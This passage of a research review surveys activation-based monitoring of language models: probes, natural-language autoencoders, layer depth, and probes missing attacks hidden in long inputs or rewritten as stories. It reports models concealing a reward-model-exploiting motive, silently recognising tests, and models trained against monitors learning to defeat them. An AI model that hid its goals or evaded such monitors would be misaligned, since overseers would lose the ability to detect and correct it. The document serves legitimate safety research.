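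The margin can be unreliable. On the code task, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.94 for the trained monitor. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored slightly higher than the trained monitor, at 0.82 against 0.80, but the interval for the difference included zero. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that the trained monitor had too little data for Gemma, because Gemma's dataset was less than half the size of Qwen's. They don't explain why the margin failed for Qwen. The planted note may have affected the agent much more strongly for some code changes than for others, in which case the margin would be a poor guide to what the agent would have done without the note.

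The method also needs two known answers to compare. No single pair of logits shows whether the model has misbehaved in a long report or a series of tool calls, and the researchers caution that the margin may not work for behaviour that unfolds over long tasks.

### When the wording decides the answer

The original activations helped more in difficult cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had mattered, which made up roughly 13% to 17% of the test examples for the hint task. In these cases, the model followed the hint under both wordings, so its answer without the hint must have changed.

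The margin did much worse on them, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The trained monitors also did worse, but the one with the original activations had the highest average score for every model, and its lead was often larger than on the full test set.

The simple model of hints predicts the margin's failure. If rewording a post is enough to flip the answer, the model was probably close to undecided without the hint. Adding 2 to the log-odds would then leave all of these cases with a similar margin, so the margin couldn't separate them. The activations must contain some other information that can separate them, but the researchers don't identify it. Each test set had only about 125 to 175 of these cases, so the size of the activations' advantage is uncertain.

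### Activations compared with the text alone

Other studies have compared tools that read activations with a predictor that sees only the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models, mostly in real user conversations, and measured which prompt edits changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses about a function with parameters named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

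They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, Opus could also use one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in English
- a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature.

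For Gemma-3-27B, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either. Gemini-3.1-Pro did worse with them, and its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the English descriptions.

The tools helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk often stands out in the activations because it appears as a concept absent from the conversation. In their own test, the cause was in the prompt, where Opus could read it. A hidden goal may be more like a fine-tuned quirk, so this null result doesn't rule out that the tools could help detect one.

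*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also found that text was enough on tests of simple facts, such as a country's currency. For Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two methods for describing activations answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as a model that received only the text. For Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored higher, 68% to 61%.

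These scores are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15's activations (47% of depth). For most kinds of fact, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as those based on the activations. An accurate description of a middle layer may therefore contain only what an engineer could learn by reading the prompt.

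### What gets lost in the description

These null results could mean that the activations hold no extra information, or that they do hold some but the tools fail to put it into words. There is good evidence for the second explanation. Like Oldfield and colleagues, Denamganaï (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. But the English descriptions of the same activations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of the information.

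The descriptions also left out much of what was plainly in the conversation. Denamganaï asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones, and measured its gain on a scale where 0% is its score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect score. The gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript, compared with 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the descriptions.

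Descriptions of activations can also contain facts that the monitored model wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues trained the describing model, but not the monitored model, on facts about invented people. One method still named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time, so the answers must have come from the describing model's training.

Even an accurate description may omit the causal link a monitor needs. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases where an edit changed the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but included a causal link between them in only three cases.

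Probes avoid this step because they turn activations directly into a score. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) studies how to stop agents early when they are going to fail. In its tests, activation probes consistently outperformed detectors that used simple features of the agent's behaviour. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, stopping runs early saved 41.6% with the probe and 9.9% with the behavioural features. Adding those features to the probe did not improve it further. But the study compared the probe only with simple features, and a capable language model reading the whole transcript might have done better.

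The advantage over monitors of that kind can be small. In the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probes beat the strongest text monitors by only 0.010 AUROC on one benchmark and 0.004 on the other. Those monitors read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, and giving them the reasoning might have closed the gap. The probes' main advantage may be that they need much less compute.

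Activations have a clearer advantage when the output lacks the information. Two examples are the same study's matched denials of a hidden goal and the guard models whose safety scores were at chance on unsafe tool use.

### What later layers may add

If activations do hold information that can't be found elsewhere, it may not be in the middle layers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for information available only in a model's own activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on that question or another model's. Both probes used activations, so this test doesn't compare activations with text.

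Across all questions, a model's own activations were not consistently better than another model's at predicting whether it answered correctly. This is partly because the models got the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Another model's activations could therefore predict the result by reflecting how hard the question was.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. A model's own activations still had no advantage for mathematics, but they did better for factual questions. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the advantage, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across four models.

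This advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the models and grew towards the last layers. The researchers suggest that it reflects each model's success at retrieving a fact from memory, which builds up through the layers. At least for this task, another model's activations are the poorest substitute for a model's own in the later layers.

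Later layers may also help predict how a model will respond to an unsafe request. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of requests to Llama-3.1-8B: safe requests, unsafe requests it refused and unsafe requests it answered. They compressed each layer's activations to two dimensions and looked for lines that separated the groups.

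In the early layers the groups were mixed together. In deeper layers, one line separated safe requests from unsafe ones and another separated refusals from compliance. The two lines became nearly perpendicular, so detecting that a request is unsafe and refusing it seem to be largely separate.

Han and colleagues used this separation in a detector called SafeSwitch, which multiplies the scores of two probes:

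p(harmful response) = p(unsafe request) × p(compliance)

Suppose the first probe gives a request a 90% chance of being unsafe. If the chance that the model complies is 20%, the product of the two is 0.18, below SafeSwitch's threshold of 0.5. If a cleverly worded version of the request raises the chance of compliance to 80%, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch steers the model towards a refusal. A monitor that measured only whether the request was unsafe would treat the two versions alike.

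Before the model had written anything, the detector did better on deeper layers, and probes on the last few layers had F1 scores above 85%. A single probe trained directly to predict harmful responses scored at least 4 points lower. When the model wrote three tokens before the compliance check, the combined score rose above 90%. The extra tokens helped the compliance probe but made the probe for unsafe requests worse, probably because they aren't part of the request.

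These results don't establish that middle layers detect danger and later layers determine the response. The probe for unsafe requests also improved towards the last layers, whereas Jiao and colleagues found that harmful content was easiest to detect in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The studies used different models and types of probe, and Jiao and colleagues averaged over the whole text, while Han and colleagues used only the end of the request. Part of the improvement after three tokens may not require activations, because a reply that opens with "I can't help" can be identified as a refusal from its text.

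## Does a middle-layer monitor stay reliable in use?

A monitor on a middle layer can work on inputs far longer than its training examples, but only if it is designed to handle long inputs. In tests on Google's Gemini, one probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in long inputs and another missed 3%, although both read the same layer. Attacks from unfamiliar sources remain hard to catch without many false alarms. Training the monitored model further can also change the signal that the monitor reads.

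### Short training examples, long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report no comparison with other layers, so their results are about how to design and train probes, not which layer to use.

Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short. The researchers made long test inputs by attaching whole code repositories to short requests, some harmful and some harmless. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

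The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × Σ w · hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation vector at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.1, just enough to raise an alarm if the threshold is zero. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the attack.

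An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh a few relevant ones.

The researchers' MultiMax probe applies several learned scoring rules and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each. Extra tokens can't lower these maximum scores, but each adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold at random, a harmless 1,000-token input would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token one 59% of the time.

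The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The best designs also relied on maximums.

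| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short inputs | False alarms, ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
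| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Training the attention probe on long inputs cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%. The layer therefore held the information, but the probe trained on short inputs failed to extract it. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the chips' memory.

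The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs, missed 14% and 21%. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks (standard tricks for getting around a model's safety training), missing 2% compared with Flash's 9%.

These figures also depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they treated it as 50 times as bad, the selected probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary short inputs fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but it missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

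### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, so a company can apply it to all traffic and save the language model for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the request.
- If the score is between the thresholds, the language model decides.
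- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request.

This combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. The paper gives the share of cases passed to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The uncertainty is large, and many of the intervals overlap.

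The combination of probe and language model uses both the monitored model's activations and the text, but an attack that gets a very low probe score never reaches the language model. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Attacks from unfamiliar sources

A probe can fail on unfamiliar kinds of attack even when the inputs are short, as TACIT did on benchmarks left out of its training. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran a similar test on jailbreaks, prompt injections and openly harmful requests, using three open models and 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. For each of the nine, they trained a probe on the other datasets and measured how well it ranked the attacks in the omitted dataset above a shared set of harmless prompts.

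David and Fomin describe the layers they probe as about two-thirds of the way through each model, but the layers they list are later. The main results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B come from layer 31 of 32 (97% of depth), so the study is mostly evidence about probes near the end of a model.

The researchers also tested whether adding a short instruction after the user's message would help. The instruction is to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The software then discards the instruction and returns to the saved state of the conversation, so the answer the user receives doesn't change. As a control, the researchers used an instruction to label the input "A" or "B", with no meaning given for either letter.

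The table shows averages over the nine held-out attack datasets, calculated from the study's results for each one.

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, A or B | AUROC, malicious or benign | Caught at 1% false alarms, no instruction | Caught, A or B | Caught, malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
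| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Asking the model to classify the input improved the probe's overall ranking about equally whether the labels named the real classes or were meaningless. Unrelated text in the same place made almost no difference for Llama and Qwen, so the improvement in those models doesn't come simply from adding words. Naming the real classes mattered more at the strict threshold, where meaningless labels made Llama's probe perform worse than it did with no instruction.

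A company that doesn't know which attacks to expect can't rely on average detection rates, because the rates vary widely between datasets. With the malicious-or-benign instruction, Llama's probe caught 94% of one set of openly harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the same instruction, Qwen's probe caught only 0.5% of the attacks in one prompt-injection dataset, down from 15% without it.

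David and Fomin also tested an earlier layer in each model, using four probe designs that combine information from every token. Without an instruction, the earlier layer had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.016 on average. With the malicious-or-benign instruction, its average lead shrank to 0.007. This would fit the two-phase account. The instruction makes a verdict the model's next output, so the last layers should represent that verdict more clearly. But even these earlier layers were late in the model (layer 27 of 32 in Llama, 84% of depth), so the study doesn't show how a middle layer would compare.

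### Turning an activation into text

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, but an auditor may not know what to look for. A natural language autoencoder, one of the tools that gave no advantage in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, describes an activation in English without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained it in the following way:

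1. Record the activation vector h at one token and one layer of the model under study.
2. Give h to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in place of an ordinary token. The verbalizer writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which has just the layers up to the one recorded. The reconstructor produces a vector ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared distance between h and ĥ small, and train the reconstructor to reduce the same distance.

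The idea is that a description has to contain much of the information in the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and using the autoencoder gives 0.3, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

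A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage, so the verbalizer's descriptions start out as imitations of those guesses.

Most of the results come from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four autoencoders released for open models use about the same depth, such as layer 53 of 80 (66%) in Llama-3.3-70B.

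### What did the audits find?

Auditors have found useful leads in the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

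The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. It also reports them on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

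No one can directly check what the model believed, but the measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed the conditions. For example, it stayed the same or fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

Reading the output still mattered. When a test gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, so they could have missed some of these remarks, but even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

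The strongest evidence about depth comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in its reward model (the system that scores answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it.

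For this game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the midpoint, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the reward model that connected them. The earlier layer therefore revealed more than the later one, but this is one hidden motive in one model, and the researchers already knew where to look.

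### Descriptions can be false

Many of the claims in these descriptions are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder made about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading descriptions for broad themes and checking conclusions with other methods.

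An autoencoder's descriptions can be mostly false and still give a good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one that began with Claude's honest guesses and one that began with deliberately false statements. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims were accurate. Training had reduced the honest version's accuracy from 21%.

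One likely reason is that a few correct words account for most of the explained variance. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each honest guess, which describes that token, still explained 67% of the variance.

Training did remove some irrelevant material. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it didn't help the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can help it, so training is less likely to remove them.

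Auditors most need to trust claims about hidden motives, but they can't check those claims against the transcript, as they can with claims about the text.

### Several layers and positions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether more activations would improve an autoencoder. They started with one for Qwen3-8B that read layer 24 of 36 (67% of depth) at one token. Their improved version received the activations from layers 8 to 35 at that token and a learned combination of layer 24's activations at all earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, they also rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones.

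The improved version did better on most tests, including recovering a secret word and inferring when a book was written. Reading more layers helped most with information that was clearer earlier in the model. For six secret words, the original autoencoder recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, though it was trained only on layer 24. When the researchers added a concept to the activations at layer 12 (33% of depth), the autoencoder described the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

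The other changes had narrower effects. Adding earlier tokens mainly helped to date books, and the final stage of training made claims about the text more accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague. So not all of the improvement comes from reading several layers.

Results didn't improve on two tests, inferring a blogger's age and telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint. That can't be true of hints in general, because monitors that Oldfield and colleagues trained on a different task predicted changes caused by hints well. The autoencoder may instead leave the information out, because its training rewards only information that helps rebuild the activation.

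More training didn't always help either. All the scores rose in the first 100 steps, but later the scores for dating books and for describing how the model solved a mathematics problem fell, even as reconstruction kept improving.

The best tokens to read also depend on what the monitor is looking for. The secret words were easiest to recover at the start of the model's reply, so averaging activations over more tokens made them harder to find. When the model invented a fact, the signs were spread over the whole false passage, and averaging over it helped. A monitor that reads the right layer can still fail if it reads the wrong tokens or averages over too many.

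Describing every token is too slow for live monitoring, because each description is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which tokens are worth describing. Choosing tokens by the structure of the chat alone, such as where the user's message ends, usually worked better than choosing them by signals computed from the model's activations. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens kept 95.8% of the success rate from describing them all.

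### When the model's training changes

The best layer to monitor can change when a company updates its model, as it did when Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned a model. Replaying stored conversations through the old model loses little accuracy, but it reveals nothing new about the updated model.

Some readouts still work after small updates to the model. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it, using three words per model to make 12 fine-tuned copies. They then applied each original model's autoencoder to its copies without retraining it. The secret word appeared in the autoencoders' descriptions at 14% to 27% of the tokens.

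The researchers also compared copies of the same model on identical prompts that contained none of the secret words. The descriptions included a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the tokens and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The autoencoder must therefore have recovered the word from the changed activations. But the fine-tuning was narrow and created no incentive to hide the word from a monitor.

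Models trained against an activation monitor can learn to defeat it, and placing the monitor in a middle layer does not by itself prevent this. Engineers have good reason to keep a probe's score out of the training objective. If they train on it, a falling score is no longer good evidence that the behaviour the probe detects has become rarer.
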